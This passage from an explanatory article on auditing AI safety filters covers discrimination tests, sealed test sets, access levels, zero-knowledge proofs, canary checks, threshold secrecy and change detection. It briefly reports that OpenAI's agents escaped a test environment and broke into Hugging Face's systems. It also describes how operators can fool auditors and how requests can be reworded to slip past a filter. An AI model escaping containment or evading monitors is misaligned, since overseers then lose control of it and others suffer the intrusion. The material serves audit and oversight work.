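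Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, warn that the threshold test is sensitive to the exact form of the model and that the data alone don't determine its estimates. This is a notable concession, since Goel helped to invent it. Their alternative needs weaker assumptions. If a group has both a lower decision rate and a higher success rate than another, it faces a higher threshold, provided that decisions about the two groups are similarly difficult. (The formal condition is that the share of people who belong to one group rises or falls steadily with risk.)

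Outsiders could try this on content moderation. If a platform removed a smaller share of posts in Maltese than in English, and more of the Maltese removals were correct, it would probably be using a higher threshold for Maltese. But Maltese posts may be much harder for a filter to classify, which could violate the condition the test relies on. The simpler test also shows only which threshold is higher, so it can't produce a cost ratio.

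### Sealed tests and inside access

Test cases lose much of their value once the operator has seen them. The 120 exam questions came from a public benchmark, so an operator could exempt exactly those questions from its filter. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) built a model that was over 99% accurate on an auditor's test set but under 30% accurate on fresh cases of the same kind. They trained it on the test cases with correct labels, surrounded by near-copies with the label a dishonest operator would prefer. Similar attacks worked even when the operator knew only a small part of the test set. An auditor therefore needs to keep the cases secret until the operator can no longer change its model, and to use new ones for each audit.

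Researchers disagree about whether auditors also need to see inside the system. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access, which shows an auditor only the system's outputs, is the minimum for an informative audit and has advantages because it shows directly how the system behaves. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more access than this.

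In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied how many queries each could make and how much of the audited model it could see. More queries usually helped much more than access to the model's internals when the task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, but internals mattered more for detecting lies by language models. Lie-detecting auditors with 100 examples and one internal layer scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while those with 3,000 examples and no internals scored 0.90. Even with the most data and access, the auditors averaged only 0.67 on kinds of lie they hadn't trained on.

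False-positive rates and miss rates are averages of outputs too, so an auditor with enough suitable cases can probably measure them from outside. An outsider mainly lacks the operator's real traffic and the filter's scores. In the million-request example, setting B let through about 999,000 requests, 10 of them harmful. If nine of those 10 scored in the top 1% of the requests that passed, an inspector with the scores could find the nine by reading about 10,000 requests. The inspector could also use the scores to work out how many false alarms the operator accepted to avoid one more miss.

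AI companies have recently begun to admit outside inspectors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce that covers safeguards as well as the models' alignment and monitoring. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Altman had promised "employee level" access but that the pilot appears much more restrictive.

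The terms of access limit what outsiders can test and publish. Earlier in the year, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven agreed questions. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. On those terms, an inspector could publish a miss rate only if OpenAI had agreed to the question and to releasing the number.

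More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter calling for inspectors to have full editorial control and no payment that depends on their findings. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least every quarter. For outsiders to test a threshold, those reports would need to include both error rates. Auditors already have inside access to the EU's largest platforms, but their reports have included little about either rate.

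### Cryptographic proofs

An operator can also prove some facts about its model without showing it to anyone. Luck and colleagues describe the method with the example of an insurer whose model approves or denies claims. For a filter with a threshold, it would work like this:

1. The operator publishes a commitment to its model and threshold, which is a code computed from them and a secret random number. The code reveals nothing about either, but the operator can't later pretend that it stands for a different model or threshold.
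2. The auditor supplies test cases, each with a label that says whether it is harmful.
3. The operator runs the committed model on the cases, compares each score with the threshold and counts the errors.
4. The operator produces a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the auditor that the calculation was correct and reveals nothing else about the model.
5. Once the filter is in use, the operator can attach a similar proof to each decision, so that a user can check that the approved model and threshold produced it.

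The threshold could be public while the model stays secret. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a proof system for large language models, hides the model's weights, intermediate calculations and training data. The random number in the first step is needed because a row of weights may have only a small range of possible values. Without it, an auditor could guess a row, compute its code and confirm the guess.

The main practical obstacle is the amount of computation required, because the proof has to cover every calculation behind a decision. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) describes ZKAudit, a system that can prove facts about a recommender model and about MobileNet v2, an image classifier small enough to run on a phone. It can check a platform for censorship, for example. Some safety filters are also small, but Anthropic's probe reads the main model's activations, so a full proof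 of its decisions would have to cover much of the main model too.

Sampling would reduce the number of decisions the operator has to prove. The operator would first commit to its complete log of decisions, and the auditor would then pick 300 at random. If the operator can prove that it applied the committed model and threshold to all 300, the auditor can be 95% confident that it did so for at least 99% of the log.

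An operator can prove how often the model's answers differ from the labels, but not that the labels are right. Depending on the rule used to assign the labels, an operator could prove that all of Fable 5's 43 blocks on exam questions were false positives, or that none were.

### Operators that recognise the auditor

An operator may behave better when it knows someone is checking. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a case that Reuters reported in 2025. Japanese regulators were looking for scams in Meta's public ad library. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names they searched for, ran the same searches and deleted the scam ads it found. This made Meta look more compliant without the expense of checking all advertisers.

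An operator can distort an audit's result by changing a few answers. Godinot and colleagues calculate that changing two answers can hide a gap of one percentage point in an audit of 400 cases split equally between two groups. An operator tested on 400 harmless requests could lower its measured false-positive rate by one percentage point by changing four answers. In Goyal and colleagues' simulations, auditors who saw only yes-or-no outputs did no better than chance at spotting swapped answers, however many queries they made. With full access to the model's internals, their average score rose to about 0.7, which is still far from reliable.

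One defence is to send some of the same cases from an ordinary account and compare the answers. Godinot and colleagues call these cases canaries. If the operator changes two of 400 answers and fails to recognise 80% of canaries, then by their formula five canaries would expose the manipulation only about 2% of the time.

Under the new protocol, an operator who wants to cheat has to change more answers. The operator answers 2,000 cases and commits to the answers before the auditor looks up 400 of them. The auditor uses private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique that hides which entries someone reads. To be 95% sure of hiding the same gap, the operator could change about 220 answers, and five canaries would then catch the cheating about 37% of the time. That many changes would certainly be enough, but a careful operator might need fewer, which would lower the risk of detection.

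Each lookup takes about a millisecond for a table of a million yes-or-no answers. In simulations with real datasets, the protocol often roughly doubled the chance of catching a cheat. It helped little with a set of hate speech posts in which the smaller group made up 8% of cases, and detection there remained unlikely even with 50 canaries.

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) proves a more general limit. If the operator knows exactly what the auditor expects an honest system to look like, it can always choose answers that seem both fair and honest. The auditor therefore has to know something the operator doesn't, such as which accounts belong to the audit. Keeping this secret is easy when testing harmless requests but much harder with harmful ones, because a tester who asks for permission normally has to identify themselves. Miss rates are therefore harder for outsiders to measure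 than false-alarm rates, and easier for operators to fake. An operator could reduce this problem by giving permission in advance and letting the auditor choose the accounts and the timing.

### Does publishing a threshold help evaders?

Operators often object that people will use a published threshold to avoid detection. The objection is strong when people can see or calculate their own scores. If a platform blocked accounts that posted more than 50 times an hour, spammers who knew the limit would post 50 times. The platform might then lower the limit to 30 and block more harmless users. Someone with a copy of an open classifier could reword a request until its score fell below the published threshold.

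The argument is much weaker when scores are hidden. A wanted man who knows that the Met's threshold is 0.64 can't tell what score his face will get. Someone trying to get past a chatbot's filter learns more from seeing which attempts it blocks than from knowing the threshold for a score they can't see.

An operator that still considers the threshold too sensitive to publish can show it to an auditor in confidence or publish only a commitment to it. It can also publish the cost ratio it used to choose the threshold. If the scores are hidden, an attacker can learn very little from the ratio about how to word a request, but the public gets a specific claim that an auditor can check.

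### Changes after the audit

An audit result can go out of date the next day, because the operator can retune a filter on its own servers without telling anyone. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) considers a platform that deliberately shows the auditor a fair model and then switches to another. Most changes are probably innocent, though. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that a model's configuration can drift while the provider considers it the same model and keeps its name.

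Outsiders can repeat a test to check whether a system has changed, and this can be very cheap. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 online language model services every hour for over four months. They asked for one token (a word or part of a word) in reply, along with the probabilities the model gave to its most likely choices. These probabilities vary even when the model hasn't changed, so the researchers compared averages over repeated requests. They found 37 suspected changes across 29 services. In tests on models they had altered themselves, the method could detect a single step of extra training. Hourly checks cost about $0.14 a year per service, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods.

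One method meant to make monitoring cheap for ordinary users needs the probabilities a language model assigns to its outputs, but only 23% of the services reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) has the same aim. Both methods look for changes in the language model, so an operator can change a separate safety filter without affecting how the model responds to a test prompt such as "x".

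To monitor a filter's threshold, a tester needs cases close to it. The tester could, for example, find 200 harmless requests that the filter only just blocks or allows, and resend them every day. If a new threshold changed the outcome for 2% of such requests, there would be about a 98% chance that at least one of the 200 outcomes changed. The tester would first have to repeat the requests over a short period to see how often outcomes vary by chance. A lasting change would show roughly when the operator altered something, but not what.
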